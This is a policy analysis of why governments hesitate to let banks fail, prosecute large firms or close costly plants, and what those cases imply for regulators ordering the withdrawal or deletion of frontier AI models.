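Governments have usually protected the depositors and lenders of large banks, even after saying they would not, because a bank's failure can hurt people who never dealt with it. They have been much more willing to let shareholders lose money. This record suggests that when people depend on a company's services, governments protect those services more than they protect the company's owners.

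| Case | Shareholders | Lenders and bondholders | Depositors or clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | Lost nearly everything | Protected | Protected, including those above the insurance limit |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Lost everything | Lost heavily | Some could not reach their assets for years |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Lost everything | The parent company's bondholders lost heavily | Protected, including those above the insurance limit |
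| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Received about CHF 3 billion in UBS shares | Holders of one class of bond lost CHF 16.5 billion, others lost nothing | Protected |

### Why a bank's failure spreads

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of the money for years. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $95 million. It has $10 million in cash and loans worth $90 million if it waits for borrowers to repay, but only $60 million if it has to sell them this week. The bank can repay everyone if depositors are patient. If they all want their money at once, it can raise only $70 million, so the first to arrive are paid in full and the last get nothing. A depositor who expects others to withdraw should therefore hurry to do the same, even if the bank's loans are good. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this logic in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983).

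The damage then spreads to other banks. Hurried sales push down the price of similar loans and bonds that they hold, some have lent money to the failed bank, and their depositors start to worry. Businesses that relied on the failed bank for credit may be unable to pay their staff. A government that has promised not to intervene must weigh the cost of a rescue against this damage, and the rescue often looks cheap, which is the time inconsistency problem again. Duffie's *Still Too Big to Fail?* (2020) describes the economy before 2008 as "held hostage" by its largest banks.

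### Continental Illinois and the crisis of 2008

Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, had bought many bad energy loans and depended on large, uninsured deposits from abroad. In May 1984 the foreign depositors began to withdraw their money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which normally covered only the first $100,000 of each deposit, promised to protect all of the bank's depositors and lenders. It later took over most of the bank's shares and replaced its top managers.

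Officials feared for about 2,300 smaller banks that had money in Continental. Staff of the House banking committee later calculated that only 27 of those banks would have failed even if Continental's creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar. The estimate leaves out the effects of any wider panic, but it suggests that officials under pressure can overestimate the harm from letting a company fail.

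That September the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, told Congress in effect that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail. Investors learned from this that the largest banks had government protection they did not pay for. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (1990) that shares in the banks thought to be among the eleven rose after his testimony, while shares in other banks fell.

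In March 2008 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, helped JPMorgan Chase buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. Six months later the government found no buyer for Lehman Brothers, which was larger, and let it file for bankruptcy with more than $600 billion in debts. A money market fund that held Lehman's debt could not repay its investors in full, and investors then pulled money out of similar funds. The day after the bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. In October Congress approved $700 billion for further rescues. Britain put £46 billion into the Royal Bank of Scotland.

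Lehman's failure did not clearly show that officials were willing to carry out the threat. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, has said that he had no legal power to save the firm because it lacked adequate collateral. The economist Laurence Ball argues in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) that the collateral was sufficient and that political criticism of earlier rescues influenced the decision. Either way, officials gave up the tough policy within two days. Duffie says in a Hoover Institution working paper that lenders were right to expect a large firm's failure to do enormous damage, because nobody had yet developed a safe way to wind one up.

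The government let Washington Mutual fail ten days after Lehman. It had about $300 billion in assets and is still the largest American bank to have failed. The FDIC seized it and sold its banking business to JPMorgan the same evening, so the branches opened as usual the next morning. Its shareholders and many of its bondholders lost their money. The FDIC could impose these losses because a competitor could take over the customers overnight.

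### Tools for letting a bank fail safely

After 2008, governments tried to make their threat to let large banks fail believable by reducing the damage a failure would cause. Large banks must now write resolution plans, or living wills, which explain how an authority could wind them up. The largest must also issue loss-absorbing debt, whose buyers know they may lose their money if the bank fails.

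An authority can use that debt in a bail-in, which makes the bank's lenders pay for its rescue. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets. It owes $85 billion to depositors and other protected creditors and $10 billion to holders of loss-absorbing debt, which leaves $5 billion for shareholders. It then loses $7 billion on bad loans, so it owes $2 billion more than it has. The authority cancels the old shares and converts $7 billion of the loss-absorbing debt into new shares. The bank now has $93 billion in assets and owes $88 billion, so it again has $5 billion of capital. Holders of that debt have exchanged $7 billion of it for shares worth $5 billion, depositors have lost nothing, and the bank stays open.

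In the United States, Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the government place a failing financial company under FDIC control if an ordinary bankruptcy would threaten financial stability, though the government has never used this power. Usually the Treasury secretary decides, after consulting the president and receiving recommendations from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The FDIC can take over the parent company and impose losses on its shareholders and bondholders while the banks it owns keep serving customers. The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to do so, but it must recover the money from the failed company or from other large financial firms.

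Some experts doubt that bail-in would work. In *Twelve years after the financial crisis*, the economist Martin Hellwig calls the European Union's resolution system "impractical" because legislators left out essential parts. When the Financial Stability Board sought comments for its *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), banks tended to call the new tools credible, while academics were more sceptical, especially about using them in a crisis that hits many banks at once.

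### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held about $209 billion in assets, and its main customers were technology start-ups. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss on bond sales. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion on the morning of 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit.

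Two days later the government promised to protect all of them, using a 1991 exception to the normal limits on deposit insurance. It did the same at Signature Bank in New York. Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders, whose stake had been worth about $16 billion four days earlier, lost everything, and its chief executive lost his job. The FDIC estimated that covering the uninsured deposits at both banks would cost about $16 billion, and it charged this to other banks, mainly large ones.

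The bank was too small for the strictest post-2008 rules, so it did not have to issue debt that could absorb losses in a bail-in. It had sent the FDIC its first resolution plan only three months earlier. Regulators had not treated it as a bank whose failure could destabilize the financial system, but they changed their minds within a weekend. Officials may be equally unsure beforehand how much harm removing a particular AI model would do.

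The case gives bank owners and executives good reason to fear failure, but large depositors little reason to check whether their bank is safe. If a regulator spared a dangerous AI model to protect the customers who rely on it, other AI customers would likewise have less reason to arrange a substitute.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was a better test of the new tools because it was on the official list of the world's most important banks. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had a resolution plan ready that would have wiped out the shareholders and turned about CHF 57 billion of loss-absorbing bonds into shares. After years of scandals and losses, customers were withdrawing money quickly, and on 19 March 2023 the government had to choose between the plan and a sale to UBS.

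Swiss authorities chose to have UBS buy Credit Suisse. UBS paid CHF 3 billion, about 94 percent below Credit Suisse's book value, and shareholders had no vote, according to Le News' *No compensation for Credit Suisse shareholders Swiss court rules* (2025). The state guaranteed up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's possible losses, and the Swiss National Bank made very large emergency loans available. UBS gave up the guarantee in August 2023 without having used it. FINMA also ordered Credit Suisse to write off CHF 16.5 billion of AT1 bonds, which can lose their value while the bank is still operating. Many bondholders were furious because shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything.

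Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter said that using the resolution plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. A review that October by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative, but it also found unsettled problems, such as how American securities law would treat bonds converted into shares. Nobody can know who was right. Officials had spent years preparing for this situation and still did not want to be the first to try a bail-in on a bank of that size. An AI regulator might hesitate for the same reason if its first withdrawal order had to target the most widely used model.

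The sale also left Switzerland with one giant bank instead of two. UBS's balance sheet became roughly twice the size of the Swiss economy, and no other Swiss bank could buy it in an emergency.

#### Inquiries and court rulings

A Swiss parliamentary committee reported in December 2024 that Credit Suisse's managers and directors were most to blame, and that the authorities had prevented a global crisis. But it criticised FINMA, the financial regulator, for relaxing capital requirements in 2017, which made the bank look stronger than it was. This forbearance, long before the emergency, left officials with fewer options when it came.

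The courts have mostly sided with the government on the rescue itself. In 2025 the Federal Supreme Court dismissed a claim by two small investors who had bought shares days before the sale and accused officials of misleading the public. It has since rejected another claim for compensation and upheld the use of emergency powers (Feller and Frey, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, 2026). In October 2026 it held that the finance ministry had lawfully cancelled or cut bonuses for the top three levels of management (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026). A lower court had said the government could only suspend those payments, but the Supreme Court found this reading of the law too narrow (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026).

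The bond write-off has done worse in court. The Federal Administrative Court annulled FINMA's order (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements on the day of the order, so the bond contracts did not allow a write-off. The government had amended an emergency ordinance that same day to authorise the order, but the court found the amendment unconstitutional. FINMA (2025) replied that the write-off had been part of a larger package to stabilise the bank, and said it would appeal. UBS appealed too, and the Supreme Court had not yet decided the case in late October 2026. Frank's *CS-Übernahme* (2026) reports that an American appeals court rejected a separate suit by bondholders against Switzerland in July.

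FINMA's order achieved its purpose more than two years before a court annulled it, and according to Swissinfo, the annulment has no effect during the appeal. The government also got what it wanted from its June 2026 order against Anthropic before a court could rule. But about 3,000 bondholders and other complainants challenged FINMA's order, and someone may eventually have to compensate investors for a loss of up to CHF 16.5 billion. An AI regulator that improvised a permanent order could face the same risk.

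### How much investors expect a rescue

Lenders have money at stake, so the interest they demand gives some evidence of whether they believe a government's threat to let a bank fail. If they expect a rescue, they will lend to a large bank at low rates even if it takes big risks. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2016), in *The End of Market Discipline?*, studied American bonds traded between 1990 and 2012 and found that financial institutions generally paid more to borrow if they were riskier, but the largest ones did not. Large companies outside finance had no such protection.

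The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) estimated this advantage in several ways. One method compared large banks' borrowing costs with those of other companies, after allowing for differences in risk. Another used share prices to calculate what insurance against a bank's default would cost if nobody expected a rescue, then compared the result with the actual price. This method assumes that shareholders get nothing from a rescue, so expectations of a rescue affect only the price of the insurance. A third compared returns on the shares of large and smaller banks.

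The advantage generally rose sharply in the 2008 crisis and fell after 2012, when governments began to adopt the reforms, but not significantly below its pre-crisis level. It was lower in countries that had gone further with reform, and higher where banks made up a larger share of the economy. It rose again during the first months of the Covid pandemic, and by one measure it doubled in March 2020, from about 10 to 20 percent.

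These figures combine how likely investors think a bank is to fail with how likely they think a rescue would be. Before 2008 few people expected a large bank to fail, so the promise of a rescue was worth little even if everyone believed in it. The return to the pre-crisis level is therefore weak evidence that the reforms achieved nothing. Large banks may also borrow cheaply for reasons unrelated to rescues, such as having more varied businesses.

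In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) tried to separate the chance that a bank becomes insolvent from the chance that the government then rescues it. They fitted a model of six large American banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, to the banks' accounts and the prices of their shares, share options and debt. Share and option prices indicate how likely a bank is to become insolvent, and debt prices then indicate how much lenders expect to lose if it does. Before the crisis, investors saw about a 5 percent chance that the government would let one of these banks fail, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025). That chance rose to around 10 percent afterwards, and later to as much as 20 percent. The model still implies an average chance of rescue of roughly 87 percent.

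Even so, the banks' cost of borrowing from professional investors rose by about 170 percent for a given risk of insolvency. A modest change in lenders' beliefs about a rescue can produce an increase this large. Suppose a bank has a 1 percent chance of becoming insolvent this year, and a lender would then lose $50 of every $100 unless the government stepped in. If the lender sees a 5 percent chance of no rescue, its expected loss is 2.5 cents per $100. At 13 percent, it is 6.5 cents, which is 160 percent more. A threat can therefore affect behaviour even if most people expect the government not to carry it out.

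The direction of the change is more reliable than the exact probabilities. An earlier version of the research, which Duffie described in 2020, put the chance of rescue at 65 percent before Lehman's failure and about 20 percent in the decade after. The published estimates are far higher, so they depend heavily on how the researchers built the model. The researchers also inferred the probabilities from prices, which reflect investors' dislike of risk as well as their forecasts.

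### Why companies that fail together are harder to punish

A small bank can also count on a rescue if enough others get into trouble at the same time. *Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) explains why. When one bank fails, healthy competitors can buy it, so the regulator can let the owners lose everything. When many fail at once, the few survivors cannot afford to buy them all. The other buyers would be outsiders who are worse at running banks, so the regulator prefers to rescue some of the failed ones. Banks foresee this and choose similar loans, which makes them more likely to fail together. Small banks have a stronger incentive than large ones to copy others, because the regulator would not rescue them if they failed alone.

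In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012), Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole consider a central bank that can help troubled banks by cutting interest rates. A cut affects the whole economy and has drawbacks of its own, so the central bank will not make one for a single reckless bank, but it will if most banks have borrowed too much short-term money. Each bank then has more reason to take the risk when the others do, and a careful bank gives up profits without avoiding the crisis. *Does Size Matter?* (Dávila and Walther, 2020) adds that a large bank borrows more because it knows its own troubles would influence the government's decision on a bailout, and that small banks then borrow more too.

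The same could happen with frontier models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers all train on unlawful data and that withdrawing each model would prevent $3 billion of harm. If the regulator withdraws one model, its users move to the other two and lose $1 billion. If it withdraws all three, users have no alternative and lose $30 billion, while the withdrawals prevent $9 billion of harm. A developer that broke the law alone would therefore lose its model, but three that broke it together might all keep theirs. They might even win a change in the law that forgives the whole industry, the nearest equivalent to Farhi and Tirole's interest rate cut.

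An AI regulator could withdraw the models one at a time and let each return once its developer had corrected it, at a cost of about $1 billion per withdrawal. A bank regulator in a panic usually lacks such an option. This approach would work only if developers could correct the faults fairly quickly. It would also leave some unlawful models in service for a while, and the developer whose model was withdrawn first would complain of unfair treatment.

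### Arthur Andersen, HSBC and the fear of prosecuting

Prosecutors face a similar choice when a conviction could destroy a company. In March 2002 the US Justice Department charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with obstruction of justice for shredding documents about its client Enron. The firm had about 28,000 employees in the United States. Clients left within weeks because they did not want an auditor under indictment, and a conviction in June ended the firm's right to audit listed companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but the firm's business had already collapsed.

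Andersen's clients moved to the four other large accounting firms, which limited the damage but made those four harder to punish. In 2005 prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over its sale of illegal tax shelters. KPMG paid $456 million and entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company keeps its promises. Permanently deleting one leading AI model could likewise reduce competition and make the next deletion order more harmful to users.

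HSBC received the same kind of agreement in December 2012, after it had let Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers launder at least $881 million and had broken American sanctions. The bank paid $1.9 billion and accepted an outside monitor for five years. Lanny Breuer, who ran the department's criminal division, defended the decision by citing the danger that charges would have posed to the bank and the financial system. A 2016 report by Republican staff of a House committee found that some of the department's lawyers had recommended prosecution, and that British officials had warned of the consequences for markets.

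In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 agreements made between 2001 and 2014 that let companies avoid conviction, and found that prosecutors had charged any individual employees in only 34 percent of them. In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), he shows that large public companies often received these agreements, while most of the companies that prosecutors convicted were small. The FTC's orders to delete AI models follow a similar pattern.

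Prosecutors may have exaggerated the danger, however. Gabriel Markoff used Garrett's data in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) and found no publicly traded company that had gone out of business because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. This does not prove that HSBC would have survived, since prosecutors may have convicted only companies they expected to survive. But two large banks, Credit Suisse and France's BNP Paribas, stayed in business after pleading guilty to crimes in the United States in 2014 and paying billions of dollars. American regulators had agreed not to take away their licences.

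### How removing a model differs from closing a bank

Prosecutors feared that charging HSBC would bring down the whole bank, but an AI developer can survive the withdrawal of one model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The argument that a company is too important to fail therefore does little to protect any single model.

Withdrawing a model also doesn't cause the equivalent of a bank run, because customers who leave early free computing power for those who stay, instead of taking cash that others may need, as depositors do. The regulator can therefore announce an investigation or give customers three months' notice without making the model worthless in the meantime. Bank regulators often have to finish their work over a weekend, before depositors can react. An AI regulator would need to move that fast only if the model were doing serious harm.

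Bail-ins are an imperfect model for withdrawal orders because they punish a bank's owners while keeping its service going. A withdrawal order stops the service and leaves the developer's owners in place. If the developer's offence is in the past, an authority could imitate a bail-in by making the owners pay heavily while customers keep the model. That would not work for a model that is itself dangerous, because the danger would continue with the service.

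The comparison with banks is closer if an order covers all of a developer's models at once, because the developer might then be unable to pay its lenders and suppliers. A government would have much the same reason to hesitate as the Swiss government had with Credit Suisse, but it would have no resolution plan to fall back on.

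## Whether courts and governments close costly plants

Like frontier models, factories, dams and power stations require most of their spending before they produce anything. That money is sunk by the time a court or government decides whether to close one. In six well-known American and European cases, authorities had to decide whether to close an expensive asset that was unlawful or that many people considered dangerous. Three of the six ended up in use, and the three that closed had cost the most.

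### Atlantic Cement

In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 1970, neighbours of a cement plant near Albany sought an order against its dirt, smoke and vibration. The plant had cost more than $45 million, roughly $380 million in today's money, and employed over 300 people. The trial court put the neighbours' permanent losses at $185,000. Until then, New York courts had stopped any nuisance that did substantial damage, however much the order cost the polluter. In 1913 the Court of Appeals had upheld an order against a pulp mill worth over $1 million because it polluted a farmer's stream.

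In 1970 the judges abandoned that rule. They ordered the plant to stop, but said the order would lapse once the company had paid for the neighbours' past and future losses. By the trial court's estimate of those losses, the company could buy the right to continue for about 0.4 percent of what the plant had cost.

*Judicially Licensed Pollution*, a law journal's comment on the case, notes that the trial judge cited the size of the investment as one reason for refusing to close the plant. Strictly, this was the wrong figure, because the money was already spent and closure would have destroyed only the plant's future earnings. But the plant had opened only in 1962 and presumably had many profitable years left, so those earnings were almost certainly worth far more than $185,000. The judges would probably have reached the same result had they ignored sunk costs.

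The judges also considered giving the company 18 months to solve the dust problem, but rejected the idea because they doubted that they would enforce the deadline, which is a time inconsistency problem. The plant already had the most modern dust controls available, and one company could not speed up research across a whole industry. If nobody had found a solution by then, they wrote, a court "would be hard put to close down this one cement plant". They also saw that the threat of closure would put pressure on the company to settle, the same hold-up problem that arises in deletion suits.

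Judge Matthew Jasen dissented, accusing the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong". He would have set the 18-month deadline, partly because the company had known about its neighbours when it built the plant. He also argued that a company that had paid for permanent damage would no longer have a reason to reduce it. The majority replied that the risk of such payments would encourage cement companies to do research. Jasen was right about this plant, since polluting less would not reduce what the company owed these neighbours, but the majority's point holds for plants that nobody has sued yet.

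### Reserve Mining

Reserve Mining processed low-grade iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and dumped 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. The waste contained asbestos-like fibres, which had reached Duluth's drinking water. In April 1974, after a long trial, Judge Miles Lord ordered the company to stop dumping immediately. The plant shut only briefly. According to TIME's *Pollution the Classic Case*, three appeal judges met at night around a restaurant table in Missouri and suspended the order.

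In June the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the closure order for another 70 days, on condition that Reserve promptly prepared a plan to deal with the waste, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Reserve Mining Co. v. United States* (1974). The next year the Eighth Circuit (1975) ruled that the dumping posed a potential threat to public health and had to end. But the judges considered the danger neither "imminent" nor "certain", according to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*. They did not think it justified immediately closing a plant that supplied 12 percent of the country's iron ore. Reserve would have to move its waste onto land instead.

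The court also ruled that if the company and the state could not agree on a site, Reserve would have to stop dumping within a year of the final administrative decision. They did not agree, and in 1976 a district judge applied the rule (Environmental Law Reporter, 1976). The appeal court upheld his deadline of 7 July 1977. The two sides then settled on a site, Reserve received more time to build there, and the dumping ended in 1980.

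This deadline was more credible than the one the New York judges had rejected, because Reserve could comply and stay in business. Complying was also cheaper than the company had said. By late 1974 it put the cost of a land site at $243 million, less than half of what it had claimed earlier in the case, according to Resources' *Toxic Waters*. A court that asks an AI developer for the cost of retraining a model should expect similar exaggeration.

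The compromise was also slow. The dumping ended six years after Lord's order, and each additional year at 67,000 tons a day could put more than 24 million tons of waste into the lake.

### The Tellico Dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, began building the Tellico Dam in 1967. In 1973 a biologist found the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the stretch of river that the dam would flood. Four months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which barred federal agencies from destroying habitat that endangered species need. The government listed the fish as endangered in 1975. TVA kept building throughout. By its own account, the project was more than half finished when the Act took effect and 70 to 80 percent finished when the fish was listed.

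Opponents sued in 1976. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts, the trial judge agreed that the dam would probably put the fish's survival at risk, but refused to stop a project that was about 80 percent complete. He pointed out that TVA had spent $78 million and could not recover $53 million of it.

The $53 million was sunk, so it was no reason to finish the dam. TVA could still recover the other $25 million by stopping, so that money should have counted against finishing. The small amount of work left gave the judge a better argument, because it could make the dam worth finishing for the same reason that Dewatripont and Maskin's lender keeps funding a bad project.

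In June 1978 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that work on the dam had to stop. The majority read the Act as requiring agencies to prevent extinctions "whatever the cost", and found no exception for projects already under way. Congress had kept funding the dam every year, but the Court held that budget votes could not repeal the Act without saying so.

Congress then set up a committee of senior officials with the power to exempt individual projects. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, on economic grounds rather than because of the value of the fish. Its staff had left out the sunk costs and found that the remaining costs, including the value of the land under the reservoir, exceeded the benefits still to come by about $700,000 a year. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist and a member of the committee, remarked that the dam did not pay even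 though it was 95 percent complete.

The dam's supporters in Congress attached an exemption to a spending bill later that year. President Carter signed the bill in September, and TVA filled the reservoir in November. The fish survived in other populations, which biologists found in the following years. The government took it off the endangered list in 2022.

Closing Tellico would have hurt no users, and an official body had found that it was not worth finishing. It opened anyway because its supporters could change the law. If a judge ordered the destruction of a frontier model under the Copyright Act, Congress could likewise amend the Act before the developer ran out of appeals.

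### The Ilva steelworks

The steelworks in Taranto, in southern Italy, shows how long a government can resist closing a plant. In July 2012 a judge ordered the seizure of its "hot area", the furnaces and related equipment that turn raw materials into steel. Court-appointed experts had attributed 386 deaths over 13 years to industrial emissions. That December, Mario Monti's government issued a decree that let the plant keep operating for up to three years while its owner cleaned it up. Italy's Constitutional Court upheld the arrangement in 2013, ruling that the state may balance health against employment.

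Later governments extended the deadlines, took over the plant's management and issued more decrees. In 2015, after molten metal killed a worker, prosecutors seized one of the furnaces, and the government again authorised its use by decree. The Constitutional Court struck down that decree in 2018 because it gave almost no weight to workers' safety. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had violated the rights of people living near the plant, which had kept running throughout.

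Residents then sued in Milan, and the judges asked the EU's Court of Justice how to apply the EU's law on industrial emissions. In June 2024 the court ruled that permits must take account of harm to health. If a plant poses serious and significant dangers, the authorities must suspend its operation rather than keep extending its deadlines. The Italian government could override an Italian judge by decree, but not EU law.

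In July 2026, the Milan appeal court ordered the hot area of the former Ilva plant to stop. Mantovani (2026) reported in *Ex Ilva, la Corte d'appello di Milano ordina lo stop* that judges had found people nearby still faced a high risk of serious injury. The industry minister, Adolfo Urso, said in August that little could be done about the ruling, though he feared a social and industrial "bomb", according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ex Ilva*. The government tried again in October, with a decree that let the plant's administrators keep the equipment warm until Italy's highest court ruled, and no later than 15 December.

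That court rejected every appeal on 29 October. Pace (2026) reports in *Ex Ilva, la Cassazione conferma lo stop all'area a caldo* that it found the Milan judges had followed the precautionary principle without acting disproportionately. By 6 November the administrators had switched everything off and were seeking wage support for 8,600 workers, according to Sky TG24's *Ex Ilva, tutti gli impianti dell'area a caldo sono stati spenti* (2026).

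Reuters' *Italy’s top court upholds shutdown of former Ilva steelworks* (2026) reported that, according to Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, Rome had committed around €5 billion to the plant. Officials may have been reluctant to waste that money, but the government also had reasons to resist the shutdown that were unrelated to past spending, since the plant had about 8,000 direct employees and the next general election was less than a year away.

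There was also much less to lose by closing the plant when the order came than in 2012. Il Post's *L'ex ILVA deve chiudere davvero* (2026) reports that only one of its four furnaces was still in use, and that one was only being kept warm. The group's northern factories depended on steel from Taranto, but its administrators planned to buy material abroad, and a union official in Genoa expected 35,000 tonnes of steel coil a month from January. Sky TG24's *Ex Ilva in corsa Arvedi e Jindal* (2026) reports that three days after the shutdown, the Italian steelmaker Arvedi and India's Jindal were competing to buy the group.

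Letting a blast furnace go cold does permanent damage, so shutting one down is closer to deleting an AI model than to suspending it. The European Commission has an advantage over the judge in Taranto, because a national government that wanted to protect a local developer could not issue a decree cancelling a Commission order to take a model off the EU market.

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

In the 1960s, the Long Island Lighting Company, an electricity supplier near New York City, announced a nuclear plant at Shoreham with an estimated cost of about $70 million. It eventually spent about $5.5 billion. Even without adjusting for inflation, that is far more than any AI developer is known to have spent on a final training run. The plant never sold electricity commercially.

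After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal rules required an emergency plan for the area around each nuclear plant. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that nobody could evacuate Long Island safely and refused to take part in a plan. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county. The company finished the reactor and ran it in tests at up to 5 percent power, but could not start full operation while the dispute continued.

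In 1989 the company agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar, and the state would dismantle it. In return, state officials supported electricity price increases of about 5 percent a year, which kept the company out of bankruptcy. That April, after the deal, the federal nuclear regulator granted the plant a full operating licence, which nobody used.

Customers paid most of the cost through some of the highest electricity prices in the country. Federal taxpayers contributed because the company could deduct the loss from its taxes. Shareholders also bore part of the cost, because state regulators had earlier ruled that the company had spent about $1.4 billion imprudently and could not charge customers for it.

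No authority ordered Shoreham to close. The federal regulator thought it safe enough to run, and the state got it closed by ensuring that its owner would survive financially. Long Island had other power stations, and no customers depended on this one. The arrangement was good for the company, but the public paid heavily for a plant that gave it no electricity.

### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany had 17 nuclear reactors at the start of 2011, and they had supplied more than a fifth of its electricity the year before. A centre-left government had agreed with the power companies in 2000 to phase them out, but in late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended their operating lives by an average of 12 years. Her government reversed that decision within months, after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and took the oldest reactors offline for three months. That summer, parliament ended the licences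 of eight reactors and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

The companies lost future profits on plants they had already paid for. Vattenfall, the Swedish state-owned company, wrote off more than €1 billion in 2011. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the exit but ruled that some owners deserved compensation for promised output they could no longer produce and for investments they had made relying on the 2010 extension. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion to Vattenfall. In return, Vattenfall dropped a claim for several billion euros before an international tribunal.

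RWE, another of the companies, also challenged the three-month shutdown of its reactors at Biblis. Courts ruled that the order was unlawful, partly because the state of Hesse had not given RWE a hearing first. As with the write-off of Credit Suisse's bonds, the ruling came long after the order had taken effect.

The phase-out gave Germany time to build wind and solar plants. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government delayed closing the last three reactors until April 2023. But coal plants also ran more to replace the lost nuclear power. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly through deaths from the added air pollution. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it withdrew a model and the users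 moved to one with weaker safeguards.

### Owners, substitutes and timing

| Case | In regular use when the dispute began? | Could others supply the product? | Did the public compensate the owner for closing? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Cement | Yes | Yes, other cement plants | No closure | Stayed open and paid its neighbours |
| Reserve Mining | Yes | Only in part | No closure | Stayed open and moved its waste |
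| Tellico Dam | No | Yes, for its electricity | No, the owner was public | Opened after Congress exempted it |
| Ilva | Yes | Yes, with imported steel | No, the state was running it | Furnaces shut 14 years after the first order |
| Shoreham | No | Yes, other power stations | Yes, mainly through electricity bills | Never opened |
| German reactors | Yes | Yes, with time to build | Partly, ten years later | Closed over 12 years |

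Closure may be more likely when the owner receives compensation, when people have substitutes, or when the asset is not yet in use. All three conditions held at Shoreham, so that case cannot show which of them mattered. The other cases provide only limited support for each.

Compensation helped at Shoreham, because the company would otherwise have kept fighting for its licence. In Germany, parliament closed the reactors before the government paid the companies, which had gone to court. The German owners had a strong claim because they had held valid licences. A developer that trained its model unlawfully would have a much weaker one. Paying an owner does little for other people who lose from a closure, such as the workers who were the government's main concern in Taranto. Withdrawing a frontier model is less of a threat to jobs, since the developer can keep its staff and move them to the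 next model.

Substitutes for the plants' products made the German exit possible and limited the damage at Shoreham. But judges kept Atlantic Cement open even though they wrote that it was "one of many" in its region. Italian governments protected Ilva for 14 years, although buyers could have imported steel throughout. Substitutes are therefore not enough to get a plant closed if officials care more about its workers than its product.

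A plant tends to be easier to stop before it has customers, though there is a similar exception here. Austria finished a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf in the 1970s, and in November 1978 voters decided by 50.5 to 49.5 percent not to start it. Like Shoreham, it had no customers. Tellico is the exception, because it had none either and Congress still opened it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra before launch fits the pattern, though no outsider forced it.

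The outcomes depended more on who wanted the asset to survive and whether they could undo the order. Congress could exempt Tellico from its own law. Italian governments could override a local judge until residents could rely on EU law. Germany's parliament had itself decided on the exit, and at Shoreham the state and the company both signed the deal. This explanation fits all the disputed closures partly because it was drawn from them, so it needs testing on others. It suggests that the outcome of any order against a frontier model may depend on whether the developer's political allies have the power to reverse it. Lutnick could lift the June 2026 order against Anthropic by letter, whereas changing the EU AI Act takes a vote of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

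These cases cannot show how often authorities close costly plants, because all of them are famous. A plant usually becomes famous when its owner, its neighbours and the government fight over it for years. Few people hear about a factory whose owner closes it after the first warning letter, or about an inspector who notices a breach and does nothing. Omitting the quiet closures makes authorities look weaker than they are, and omitting the ignored breaches has the opposite effect. The cases also omit plants that companies never built because they expected trouble, though the threat of closure may have had its greatest effect there.

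## What the threat does to a developer's choices beforehand

A developer chooses its data, tests and safeguards before any regulator has seen the finished model, so the threat of removal can affect those choices only through what the developer expects to happen. The threat may make developers careful even if authorities rarely carry it out, or have almost no effect even if the order is very severe.

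### The expected loss from removal

Economists usually analyse deterrence with a method that Gary Becker introduced in his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker, 1974). He assumes that people break the law if they expect to gain more from it than from doing something else. If the penalty is f and the chance of suffering it is p, the expected penalty is p × f. For someone who cares only about the average result, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain fine of $100.

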